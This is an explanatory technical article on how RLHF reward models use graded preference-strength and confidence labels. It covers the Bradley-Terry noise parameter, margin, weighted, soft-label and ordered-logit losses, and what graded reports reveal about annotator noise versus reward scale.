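# Graded preference strength and confidence reports as a guide to noise in human comparisons

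## What does a plain choice leave out, and what can a graded report add?

Reward learning is a way of training an AI system for tasks where nobody can write down in advance what counts as doing well. People pick the better output in each pair they are shown. A second program, the reward model, learns from their picks to give any output a number, called its reward. Developers then train the system to produce outputs with high rewards. For language models, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

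Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a message declining a wedding invitation, reads two drafts and picks the first. The data record only that the person chose the first draft, not whether it seemed slightly better or much better, or whether the person read both drafts carefully or chose in a hurry. A graded report is an additional answer given with the choice, such as "slightly better", "much better" or "fairly sure". How much it can help depends on what information the choice left out.

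### From choices to rewards

The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, starts from a positive score for each option: the chance that A beats B is A's score divided by the sum of the two. If each score is e raised to the power of a reward, the chance depends only on the reward gap, which is the difference between the rewards a person assigns to the two options. Adding ten to every reward changes nothing. With one more parameter, β, the formula reads:

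P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (reward of A − reward of B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of β times the gap. β is the inverse temperature, which measures how closely choices follow the gap. At β = 0 both options are equally likely, and as β grows, the probability of picking the option with the higher reward approaches 1. The temperature is 1/β, so a higher temperature means noisier choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls β the rationality coefficient and notes that the common form of the model leaves it out, which amounts to setting it to 1. The model also extends to more than two options. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), the probability of picking an option is exp(β × its reward) divided by the sum of that expression over all the options.

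The Bradley-Terry formula can also be derived from a model of noise. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) give each option a momentary value, equal to its reward plus a random error times a noise scale, and assume the person picks the option with the higher momentary value. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, this model gives exactly the Bradley-Terry formula, with the noise scale equal to 1/β.

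This model leaves out systematic human error. Someone who reliably picks the longer answer even when it is worse is not noisy in this sense. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that a single fixed β treats every departure from the rewards as uniform random error, which leaves no room for systematic bias. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues for richer models of choice. Most of the work on graded reports nevertheless uses the simpler model or a close variant.

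### Why choices fix only a product

If the gap is 1 and β is 2, their product is 2, and the chance of picking the better option is about 0.88. A gap of 2 with a β of 1, or a gap of 20 with a β of 0.1, gives the same product and therefore the same chance. A million further choices between the same two drafts would let us estimate that chance to several decimal places, but not tell which of the three combinations is correct.

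Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, meet the same problem when they try to infer a game's payoffs from how people play it, because a careful player with little at stake behaves just like an erratic player with a great deal at stake. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, concludes that the "right" temperature has no meaning until someone fixes the reward scale (the unit of the rewards).

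A researcher can fix the scale of the rewards by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) builds rewards as weighted sums of several criteria and makes the weights add up to one. Choices then determine both the weights and the temperature, provided the compared pairs differ in enough ways. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) also fixes the scale, then estimates the rewards together with a separate β for each crowdworker. Because the workers share one set of rewards, their choices can show that one worker is noisier than another. (β can go as low as −1, which covers workers who tend to pick the worse item.) A researcher can also estimate β from choices in a calibration task where the rewards are already known, and according to the survey, β is not identifiable without something of this kind. The first two methods give β only relative to a chosen scale, which doesn't measure how much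 anything matters to anyone.

Choices do contain some information about the size of a preference. If people pick one option 88% of the time in one pair and 73% of the time in another, and β is the same for both, the first gap in reward is twice the second. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that when β is known, noisy comparisons reveal more about the rewards than noiseless ones do. This is because the error rate depends on the size of the gap, whereas a person who never erred would pick the better option every time, however small the gap, and their choices would reveal only the order.

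Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the result requires strong conditions. The noise must have exactly the Bradley-Terry form, and the learner needs many judgments of every pair. Preference datasets don't have that much repetition. After removing ties, Khorasani and colleagues found that 6,764 of the 6,765 training prompts in HelpSteer2, a public collection of rated chatbot answers, had only one distinct pair of responses. With so few repeats, a reward model estimates choice frequencies by pooling pairs it represents as similar, which is only safe if β is constant across pairs.

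### Where a wrong split does damage

If β is wrong by the same factor everywhere, it does little harm. Virk and colleagues show that a wrong temperature biases the scale of the recovered rewards. But when they misstated the overall size of the rewards, using values from a tenth to ten times the true one, the estimated temperature shifted in proportion and the relative weights of the features were still estimated well. In RLHF, developers balance the reward against a penalty for straying from the original model. Pitis points out that only the ratio of the reward scale to the size of that penalty affects the result, so tuning one number makes up for any overall error in scale.

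A learner can go wrong when deciding how much to trust a single answer. Suppose it considers two possibilities equally likely, that A is better by 1 or that B is better by 1. One vote for A raises its probability that A is better from 0.50 to 0.88 if it takes β to be 2, but only to 0.62 if it takes β to be 0.5. After three votes for A, the probabilities are above 0.99 and about 0.82. A person whose β really is 0.5 picks the worse option 38 times in 100 at this gap, so a learner that assumes β is 2 will often be very sure of something false. This is the reason for letting β vary with the expected reliability of each piece of feedback, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF* proposes. The survey also reports experimental evidence that estimating β, where that is possible, helps reward learning.

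A different problem arises when β changes from prompt to prompt. Khorasani and colleagues note that multiplying the rewards and the noise on a prompt by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged, and that this factor can differ for every prompt. Rewards on two prompts then have no common unit. That matters because training a language model means doing slightly worse on some prompts to do slightly better on others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, followed 100 held-out comparisons through a training run and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, although the average loss fell.

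Whitfill and Slocum's main example has three prompts. One model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while a rival does better on the other two prompts by 0.2 each. The rival wins two of the three comparisons but is much worse overall. They prove that no method that uses only which response won can always find the most preferred model. They also argue that choice frequencies, which the Bradley-Terry approach uses to estimate the size of a preference, would not bring out the difference, because a response without an obvious spelling error and a response without harmful medical advice would both win nearly every time against their flawed counterparts. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 1 with β = 5 and a gap of 50 with β = 0.1 both give a 99.3% chance of winning. The argument seems right to the extent that people are steadier about spelling than about medicine,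 relative to what is at stake, and plain choices offer no way to check whether they are.

The same issue arises, to a lesser degree, with risk. Suppose there are three outcomes, bad, middling and good, and people choose middling over bad 88% of the time and good over middling 88% of the time. With a single β, the two gaps in reward are equal, and a coin toss between bad and good is worth exactly as much as the middling outcome for sure. But suppose people were twice as careful in the first comparison (β = 2) as in the second (β = 1). The gaps are then 1 and 2, the rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and the coin toss is worth 1.5 on average, more than the middling outcome. Skalse and colleagues show that choices between gambles would settle such cases, because they fix the utilities up to a choice of zero and unit, but RLHF datasets rarely include such choices.

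### Ways of asking for more

A plain choice doesn't show how strongly someone prefers a response, so many datasets record that too. The most common form is an ordered set of labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, participants picked one of five: A much better, A slightly better, about the same, B slightly better, B much better. Lambert describes a similar five-point scale, as well as an eight-point scale from early RLHF work that has no midpoint, so people have to favor one response. HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3 store a signed number, where the sign shows which response was preferred and 1, 2 or 3 shows how strongly. Lambert adds that developers often discard the strength and train only on which response was preferred.

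A slider replaces the words with a position on a line. It allows finer answers but also gives people more room to differ in how they use the line.

The middle option is ambiguous. "About the same" can mean that the two drafts are equally good or that the person has no idea which is better, just as a 50% choice probability in the Bradley-Terry model can come from a gap of zero or from a β of zero. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) separates these cases by offering both "tie" and "both bad / cannot judge". But the second label still combines a verdict on quality (both answers are wrong) with a report about the judge (they cannot tell).

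Other studies ask people directly how sure they are. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), a test set for models that score generated music, had annotators vote on which of two pieces followed the instructions better and which sounded better, and rate their confidence in each vote. Whitfill and Slocum instead ask what the better response would be worth in money, mainly because money, unlike a rating of "much better", has a unit.

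### Strength, confidence and agreement

In a strength report, a person states how much better one option is, and in a confidence report, how sure they are that their choice is right. A person can be very sure of a small difference. When two versions differ only by a corrected spelling error, anyone who can spell is certain which is better, but hardly anyone thinks it is much better.

Suppose a patient asks whether to stop a blood thinner before having a tooth out, and one reply says to stop while the other says to carry on. A layperson may be convinced that the difference is serious but have very little idea which reply is correct. Say they think the first has a 55% chance of being right, and that the right reply is better by 10 points on some scale. Their best guess at the gap is then only 1 point (0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 10), although the real gap is 10 points in one direction or the other.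 "Slightly better" fits the best guess, and "much better" fits the size of the real gap. A form with one row of options doesn't show which of these to report, so annotators will presumably interpret it differently. If a reward model is then trained on the label as a measure of the gap, some of what it learns about the size of gaps will reflect annotators' doubt.

Agreement between annotators is a third quantity, which describes a group, though people often use it as a stand-in for either of the others. Ten annotators will all agree on the spelling error, even though the error is small. The same ten might split five to five over a formal and a jokey way of declining the wedding, even if each of them is sure and feels strongly. Pooling their votes then gives a choice probability of 50%, the same as if they were all indifferent. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how people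 read the responses they were comparing, lists differing opinions, low confidence and uneven annotation quality as possible sources of disagreement. Only the last two have much to do with noise in any one person's choices.

The quantities tend to move together, so they are easy to confuse. Khorasani and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer3. They set aside one annotator's vote at a time, kept the cases where all the remaining annotators (at least two) favoured the same response, and checked whether the missing vote agreed. It did in 96.35% of the 3,236 cases where the others had rated the response only slightly better on average (1 to 1.5 on the three-point scale), and in all 3,929 cases where their average was higher. A rate of 100% is unusual for human judgments, and some screening of the votes before release may have contributed to it. Selecting pairs on which the others already agreed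 certainly raised both rates.

Stronger labels go with more reproducible choices, at least among pairs like these. Khorasani and colleagues say their test doesn't establish that the labels are calibrated statements of confidence, or that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 2 to 3, though their training method spaces the grades equally by default. The test also can't show whether a label of 3 reflects a large reward gap or an ordinary gap on a prompt where people make few mistakes, because nobody observes either the true gap or the true noise.

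## How do graded labels enter the training of a reward model?

Training adjusts a reward model to reduce a number called the loss, which is high when the model's rewards disagree with the annotator's choice. For a plain choice, the usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of that choice, with β set to 1:

loss = −log σ(gap)

Here the gap is the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the gap as the log odds that a person prefers one response to the other. A gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a gap of 3 means about 20 to 1.

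Suppose the annotator called the first of the two messages declining a wedding invitation "slightly better", and a partly trained reward model scores it 3 points higher than the second. The model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 95%, so the loss is only 0.05. The loss does not depend on the word "slightly". It also keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows and would reach zero only at an infinite gap, as Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*. Training stops long before that, often after one pass through the data.

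*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, lists margins and soft labels as the existing ways to use the grade. Developers have also tried weighting each pair by its grade and, more recently, learning cut-points. For the wedding drafts, margins and weights widen the gap of 3 further, while soft labels and most plausible cut-points shrink it.

### Adding a margin

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models of that name, annotators had to pick one of two responses and then say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. The Meta team turned each grade into a number m, the margin, and subtracted it from the gap:

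loss = −log σ(gap − m)

They set the margins by hand and tried two versions. From the strongest grade to the weakest, the margins were 3, 2, 1 and 0 in one version and 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 in the other. The weakest grade, which covers both a tiny difference and an annotator's doubt, has a margin of 0, so its loss is the same as it would be without margins.

With a margin of 1 for "slightly better", the loss on the wedding drafts rises from 0.05 to 0.13, the same as for a plain choice with a gap of 2. Training then widens the gap a little faster than the plain loss would, even though the annotator found the drafts nearly equal. The margin only raises the gap at which the loss becomes small, so it acts as a soft minimum and doesn't limit how large the gap can grow.

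The margin also stretches the reward scale. Suppose many people compare the same two responses, 90% prefer the first, and everyone on both sides says "much better". Without a margin, the loss is lowest when the two rewards differ by 2.2, the logarithm of nine-to-one odds. With a margin of 3, it is lowest at a difference of about 5.1, so the gap grows by almost the full margin, a number the developer picked. On the Meta team's test set, the margin similarly moved rewards toward the extremes and split them into two clusters, and larger margins had a stronger effect. The team warned that reinforcement learning algorithms can be sensitive to such shifts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta later dropped the margin because it helped less as the dataset grew.

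A developer can also calculate the margin from ratings in the data. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), a dataset of responses rated by GPT-4, the margin is the difference between the two responses' ratings. This avoids choosing a number for each grade, but it assumes that one rating point equals one unit of log odds.

### Weighting the pair

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved the strength outside the logarithm:

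loss = −m × log σ(gap)

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar labels for each pair and rounded the result, so m can be a value that no annotator chose. For example, labels of 1, 1 and 3 give an m of 2.

They describe this scaled loss as a kind of repeated sampling, in which a pair with a strong label (m = 3) counts as if it appeared three times in the data. The wedding drafts have a weight of 1, so their loss stays at 0.05 and training keeps widening the gap slowly.

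Multiplying the loss by 3 is different from multiplying β by 3. Suppose again that 90% of people prefer the first response, and everyone rates their choice "much better". The weights triple the votes on both sides, so the loss is still lowest at a gap of 2.2. If β were 3 instead, the factor would be inside the logistic function, as in −log σ(3 × gap), and the loss would be lowest at a gap of 0.73.

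Weights change the fitted gap when the two sides give different grades. Suppose nine people find the first response slightly better, each with a weight of 1, and one person finds the second much better, with a weight of 3. The weighted count is nine to three, so the fitted gap is 1.1 and the model gives the first response a probability of 75%, although 90% of people chose it. This may suit a developer who wants strong preferences to count for more, but the model's output no longer estimates how often people choose each response.

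Wang and colleagues compared the plain, margin and scaled losses in eight cases. A positive gap means the model ranks the pair as the annotators did.

| Model's gap | Annotators' label | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | slightly better (m = 1) | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 3 | much better (m = 3) | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | slightly better (m = 1) | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
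| 1 | much better (m = 3) | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | slightly better (m = 1) | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 |
| −1 | much better (m = 3) | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| −3 | slightly better (m = 1) | 3.05 | 4.02 | 3.05 |
| −3 | much better (m = 3) | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

When the model ranks the pair correctly, the scaled loss stays below 1, but the margin loss reaches 2.13 for a "much better" pair with a reward gap of 1. Wang and colleagues worry that such a high loss could lead the model away from a correct ranking. A wider gap always lowers the margin loss for that pair, so any harm would have to come from side effects on other pairs.

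The slope of the loss (how fast it falls as the gap widens) matters more here than its value, because the slope determines how strongly training changes the gap. In that same case the slopes are nearly equal, at 0.88 for the margin loss and 0.81 for the scaled loss. They differ much more at the extremes. If the model scores the rejected response in a "much better" pair 3 points above the preferred one, the slope is 2.86 for the scaled loss and 1.00 for the margin loss. If it scores the preferred response 3 points higher, the slope is 0.14 for the scaled loss and 0.50 for the margin loss. The scaled loss therefore concentrates on correcting large mistakes, while the margin loss does more to widen gaps that are already in the right direction.

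Wang and colleagues also expect the scaled loss to handle annotation errors better because, they argue, people make more mistakes when the difference is slight, and those pairs carry less weight. Khorasani and colleagues found that stronger labels go with more reproducible choices, which gives this argument some support. However, a mistaken "much better" label counts three times.

### Soft labels

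A soft label replaces the annotator's choice with a probability p:

loss = −p × log σ(gap) − (1 − p) × log σ(−gap)

The loss for a graded label is the plain loss averaged over an imaginary group in which a share p prefers the chosen response and the rest prefer the rejected one. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, Apple's report on the models behind its AI features, uses p = 0.95 for "significantly better", 0.85 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.65 for "negligibly better".

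The loss is lowest when σ(gap) equals p, or when the gap is log(p / (1 − p)). For Apple's four values, that gives gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. The wedding drafts have a soft label of 0.75, so a gap of 3 is too large. The loss at that gap is 0.80, and training pulls the gap back toward 1.10. If the annotator had said "significantly better", a gap of 3 would have been very close to the target of 2.94.

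Soft labels therefore stop the gap from growing without limit, but the developer's choice of probabilities sets the reward scale. Apple's probabilities are evenly spaced, but the gaps they imply increase more at higher grades. Going from "negligibly" to "slightly" better adds 0.48 to the gap, while going from "better" to "significantly better" adds 1.21. If Apple had used 0.99 for the top grade, the target gap for that grade would have been 4.60.

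Training on soft labels assumes that a grade corresponds to the same choice probability for every pair. If two responses differ only by a corrected spelling error, annotators may grade the corrected one as slightly better, yet nearly all of them would choose it. A label of 0.75 then treats the choice as much less predictable than it is. In the Bradley-Terry model, the annotator's grade describes the gap in quality between the responses, but the soft label is used as a measure of that gap multiplied by β, which represents how reliably people choose the better response for a given gap.

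Kim and colleagues calculate the soft label from ratings of the two responses:

p = σ(γ × difference in ratings)

Kim and colleagues illustrate the idea with pairs of short poems. Ratings of 10 and 1 give a target of 0.95, and ratings of 10 and 7 give a target of 0.7. In this formula γ takes the place of β. But the loss is lowest when the reward gap equals γ times the difference in ratings, so in training γ sets how much the reward gap should grow with each extra point of difference. Kim and colleagues choose γ by accuracy on held-out pairs. Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher reward, so the value that works best may not reflect how noisy the annotators are.

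### Learning the cut-points

Margins, weights and soft labels do not model how likely a particular annotator is to choose "slightly better" for a given pair of drafts, rather than "better" or "much better".

The term σ(gap − m) in the margin loss can't be the probability of the grade, because the probabilities of all the possible answers must add up to 1 and these values don't. With margins of 1, 2 and 3 for each of the two responses, the six values add up to 0.87 when the gap is 0 and to 2.82 when it is 5. The scaled loss has the same problem. Its corresponding term is σ(gap) raised to the power m, and the six values add up to 1.75 when the gap is 0. In the soft-label method, the developer attaches a number p to a grade after the annotator has given it, so p is not an estimate of how often that grade should occur.

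*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with the ordered logit model, a long-established statistical model for ordered answers such as star ratings. The model assumes that the annotator perceives the reward gap with a random error. Cut-points divide the range of perceived gaps into one interval per grade, and the annotator gives the grade whose interval contains the perceived gap. The error follows a logistic distribution, as does the difference between the two Gumbel errors in the Bradley-Terry model.

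The chance that the perceived gap falls below a cut-point c is σ(c − gap), where the gap is now the first response's reward minus the second's. The chance of falling between two cut-points is the difference between two such terms. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 have seven levels, from −3 to 3 with 0 for "about equal", which requires six cut-points. On the side of the first response, the probabilities are:

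P(much better) = 1 − σ(c₃ − gap)

P(better) = σ(c₃ − gap) − σ(c₂ − gap)

P(slightly better) = σ(c₂ − gap) − σ(c₁ − gap)

P(about equal) = σ(c₁ − gap) − σ(c₋₁ − gap)

The three grades that favour the second response follow the same pattern with c₋₁, c₋₂ and c₋₃. The seven expressions sum to 1, because every term except the 1 appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

Suppose the cut-points are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3. For the wedding drafts, with a gap of 3, the model predicts "much better" 50% of the time, "better" 32%, "slightly better" 11% and "about equal" 5%, with about 3% left for grades that favour the second draft. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability of the grade the annotator chose, so "slightly better" gives a loss of 2.24. Training pulls the gap toward 1, the middle of the interval for that grade. It can also raise c₂, the cut-point at 1.5, so that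 "slightly better" covers larger gaps, and it will do so if many pairs show the same mismatch.

The ordered logit model also helps explain the margin loss. In that model, the chance that the annotator gives a certain grade *or a stronger one* is σ(gap − c), where c is the lower cut-point of that grade. The margin loss uses the same expression, with the margin as the cut-point. It therefore treats "slightly better" as "slightly better or more" and puts no ceiling on the gap. No grade is stronger than the top one, so for that grade the margin loss and the ordered logit loss are identical if the margin equals the top cut-point. The margin loss therefore does fit a model of the annotator, contrary to what Afsharrad and colleagues say, but it discards the upper limit on the gap that the annotator's answer implied.

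Training learns the rewards and the cut-points together. Afsharrad and colleagues keep the cut-points in order by building each one as the one below plus a positive step. They also penalise large cut-points, because otherwise the rewards and cut-points can grow together indefinitely. Someone must also choose the strength of that penalty, which affects the reward scale. They tested a second loss that adds up a separate penalty for each cut-point and, like the margin loss, gives no probability for the grade.

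The model relies on two strong assumptions about annotators. The first is that a single random error affects both the choice and the grade, so a person who picks the worse response by mistake will more often call it slightly better than much better. The second is that all annotators use the same cut-points on every prompt, although one person may say "much better" freely and another may reserve it for cases where the rejected response gives dangerous medical advice.

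The same approach is used outside language models. In *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026), a decision-maker expresses the strength of a preference as a number of cards. The model learns cut-points, so a third card can represent a bigger or smaller step than the first. If no cards are available, the model reduces to the ordinary logistic model of choice.

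### Symmetric and free cut-points

In the wedding example, the cut-points for the second draft mirrored those for the first. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that they must if swapping the two responses simply reverses the label. At a given gap, the chance of "first much better" is σ(gap − c₃), and after a swap the chance of "second much better" is σ(gap + c₋₃). These chances must be equal at every gap, so c₋₃ = −c₃. The same reasoning then applies to the other cut-points, working inward, which leaves three to learn instead of six.

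Free cut-points let the model account for annotators who favour one position on the screen. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues report that the second response won 41.6% of comparisons and the first 36.5%. Most of the difference came from slight preferences (18.5% against 14.8%). If annotators favour the response they read last, the interval for "second slightly better" should start closer to zero than the interval for "first slightly better". But Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. In that case the difference reflects quality, and the rewards should account for it, not the cut-points.

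Afsharrad and colleagues instead justify free cut-points by loss aversion and people's tendency to react more strongly to bad things than to good ones. It isn't clear that these biases would make the cut-points asymmetric. On the form, "the first is much better" and "the second is much worse" are the same answer, so the biases would matter only if people treated one position as the reference point for the other. The symmetric version usually did better on the paper's benchmarks.

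### Ties

Statisticians worked on ties and graded comparisons long before RLHF. Rao and Kupper (1967) extended the Bradley-Terry model so that people declare a tie when the perceived difference between two options falls within a band around zero. This is equivalent to an ordered logit model with three grades and symmetric cut-points. In Davidson's model (1970), the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two options' scores. Agresti (1992) analyzed comparisons with several ordered grades.

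The difference between the models matters if ties are discarded. With a gap of 1 and a tie band from −0.5 to 0.5, the Rao-Kupper model gives the first option a 62% chance of winning, the second 18%, and a tie 20%. The odds among decided comparisons are then about 3.4 to 1, so fitting a plain Bradley-Terry model to them would give a gap of 1.23. In Davidson's model, the odds among decided comparisons don't depend on how common ties are, so the gap stays at 1 when ties are dropped.

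Wang and colleagues dropped the 22% of pairs whose averaged label rounded to zero. Their form had no "equal" option, so most of these ties came from annotators disagreeing with each other, and neither model was designed for ties of that kind.

### Grades as a share of the crowd

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) offer a justification for soft labels in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. They treat each grade as a number between 0 and 1 and assume that, for any pair of responses, the average label equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. They call this assumption the wisdom of the crowd. They propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would think the first response is better.

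The assumption fixes only the average label. If 80% of people prefer the first response and annotators can answer "better" (1), "same" (0.5) or "worse" (0), the labels could be 60% "better" and 40% "same", or 80% "better" and 20% "worse". The soft-label loss depends only on the labels' average, so with unlimited data both patterns give the same rewards. With limited data, the first pattern is more useful because its labels vary less. Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels of this kind never increase the model's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily it can fit random noise.

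They argue that their assumption is no stricter than the usual one for plain choices. The usual assumption is true almost by definition, because if 80% of people prefer the first response, then 80% of randomly selected annotators will choose it. But the assumption for grades can easily fail. Suppose everyone's preference is mild, with 80% of annotators saying "slightly better" (0.75) and 20% saying "slightly worse" (0.25). The average label is then 0.65, well short of 0.80.

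The proposed instruction could solve this, but only by asking annotators to estimate how other people would vote instead of how much better they find the response themselves. The labels would then measure expected agreement rather than strength of preference, and the corrected spelling error should get the strongest label because nearly everyone would vote for it.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses ordered grades in the reward model's output. For each response, the model gives a probability to every rating on a fixed list. The chance that the first response beats the second is the chance that a rating drawn for the first is higher than one drawn for the second. If the first is equally likely to get a 6 or an 8, and the second a 5 or a 7, the first wins in three of the four combinations, or 75% of the time. The continuous version of this approach reduces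 to the Bradley-Terry model when each response's quality follows a Gumbel distribution of fixed shape.

The basic method needs only a record of which response the annotator chose. An optional step adds labels of good, normal or bad for single responses, but neither uses reports of how strongly annotators preferred one response to the other. The paper presents the spread of a response's ratings as a measure of uncertainty, wide for ambiguous comparisons and narrow for clear preferences. It also shows that training pushes the chosen response toward the top rating and the rejected one toward the bottom. A narrow spread may therefore come from the training objective, even on pairs that annotators found hard to judge.

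## Can graded reports separate choice noise from reward scale?

The ordered logit model sorts a noisy reward gap into grades by cut-points. With β included, the chance that an annotator gives grade k or a stronger one is:

P(grade k or stronger) = σ(β × (gap − cₖ))

Here cₖ is the lower cut-point of grade k. If the form has no "about equal" option, the lowest grade in favour of the first response has cₖ = 0, and its formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula.

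### Cut-points stretch with the rewards

Multiplying every gap and every cut-point by a number s, and dividing β by s, leaves the probability of every grade unchanged. The expression inside σ becomes (β/s) × (s × gap − s × cₖ), and s cancels.

If β is 2, the gap between the two messages declining a wedding invitation is 1, and "much better" starts at 1.5, the annotator picks the first message 88% of the time and calls it much better 27% of the time. The table compares this with three other explanations of the same choices.

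| β | Gap | Cut-point for "much better" | Chance of picking the first draft | Chance of "first much better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 30 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

If we knew that the cut-point was 1.5, we could use the grades to tell β = 2 from β = 1. But nobody knows where an annotator's cut-point lies in units of reward, and a cut-point of 3 makes the two cases identical again. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) calls a model identifiable if unlimited data from it would be enough to recover its parameters. By that standard, graded labels alone do not identify β.

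Graded reports identify β relative to the cut-points, which plain choices can't do. In the first row, the log odds of picking the first draft are 2 and the log odds of "first much better" are −1. Subtracting one from the other cancels the gap and leaves β times the cut-point, which is 3. So the temperature, 1/β, is a third of the cut-point. The third and fourth rows give the same ratio (1 is a third of 3, and 10 is a third of 30).

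Researchers who study happiness surveys use a similar subtraction. *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) works with the ordered probit model, which replaces the logistic error with a normal one. It shows that once a researcher fixes the distance between two cut-points at 1, the frequencies of two answers determine the noise level, even if the noise differs between kinds of respondent. The result assumes that this distance represents the same difference in happiness for every respondent.

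Grades also leave the zero point of the rewards undetermined, as plain choices do. *ResponseRank* (2025), which presents a method for learning preference strength, notes that we therefore can't tell from the data whether a poem or a piece of code has the higher reward if annotators only compare poems with poems and code with code.

### How much a grade adds

Fisher information measures how precisely we can estimate an unknown number from an observation. With n labels, the smallest achievable standard error is normally about 1/√(nI), where I is the information in each label.

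For a plain choice, the information about β × gap is p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of picking the first response. It is highest, at 0.25, when the two responses are equally good. When β × gap is 4, the first response wins 98.2% of the time, and the information is only 0.018 because nearly every vote is the same. A hundred votes would leave a standard error of about 0.75 in the estimate of β × gap.

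If we add a grade that starts at 4 on the same scale, meaning that β times its cut-point is 4, half the annotators will say "much better" and nearly all the others will give the same response a weaker grade. Each possible answer contributes information equal to the square of the rate at which its probability changes with β × gap, divided by that probability. The three answers contribute 0.125 ("first much better"), 0.112 (first better, but not much) and 0.017 (second better). The total is about 0.25, as much as 14 plain choices provide, and the standard error from a hundred labels falls to about 0.20.

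On an evenly matched pair, the same grade raises the information only from 0.250 to 0.254. Grades help most with lopsided pairs, including those involving the spelling and medical errors that Whitfill and Slocum said could not be distinguished using choice frequencies.

This calculation assumes a known cut-point. If every pair had its own unknown cut-point, the split between "much better" and weaker grades would only determine that cut-point, and the information about β × gap would drop back to 0.018. A model that uses the same cut-points for thousands of pairs avoids most of this loss, provided annotators also use the same ones.

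A more precise estimate of the product of β and the reward gap does not separate the two. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that a plain choice gives information about only one combination of them, since any small change in β can be offset by a change in the gap. A cut-point known in units of reward gives information about a second combination. In the wedding example, the 88% choice rate requires the gap to be 2/β. With the cut-point at 1.5, the 27% rate of "much better" requires the gap to be 1.5 − 1/β. Both hold only when β is 2 and the gap is 1.

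### When the scale has no limit

When β is fixed at 1, scaling up both rewards and cut-points has the same effect as raising β. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a trained model puts every training pair inside the interval for its grade, multiplying all rewards and cut-points by any number above 1 lowers the loss. The loss approaches zero as the multiplier grows, so no finite solution minimizes it.

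Suppose an annotator labels a pair "slightly better", the reward gap is 1, and that label covers gaps from 0.5 to 1.5. The model gives the label a probability of 24%. Multiplying the rewards and cut-points by four raises the probability to 76%, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 99%. Because the label matches the reward gap, the fit keeps improving as the modeled chance of a mistake approaches zero.

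Plain choices have the same problem. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) studies how closely choices follow expected utility. It points out that if someone always picks the option with the highest value, the estimate of β, which Helzner calls sensitivity, has no upper limit. A prior, meaning an assumption made before seeing the data about which values of β are plausible, keeps the estimate finite.

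A single pair outside its interval is enough to stop the growth, because its loss increases roughly in proportion to the scale. The many contradictions in human labels make the theorem's condition less likely to hold, but a large reward model can come close to memorising its training labels, and Afsharrad and colleagues trained for eight passes through the data. Without a penalty, their cut-points grew throughout training, the outermost ones fastest. A finite run can't show whether they would have levelled off with more training.

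Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty to the loss equal to λ times the sum of the squared cut-points. With λ at 1, the cut-points settled within the first 100,000 training steps. With λ at 0.1, they settled later and in sudden jumps, and the researchers excluded models saved during those jumps. They found values of λ from 0.1 to 5 useful.

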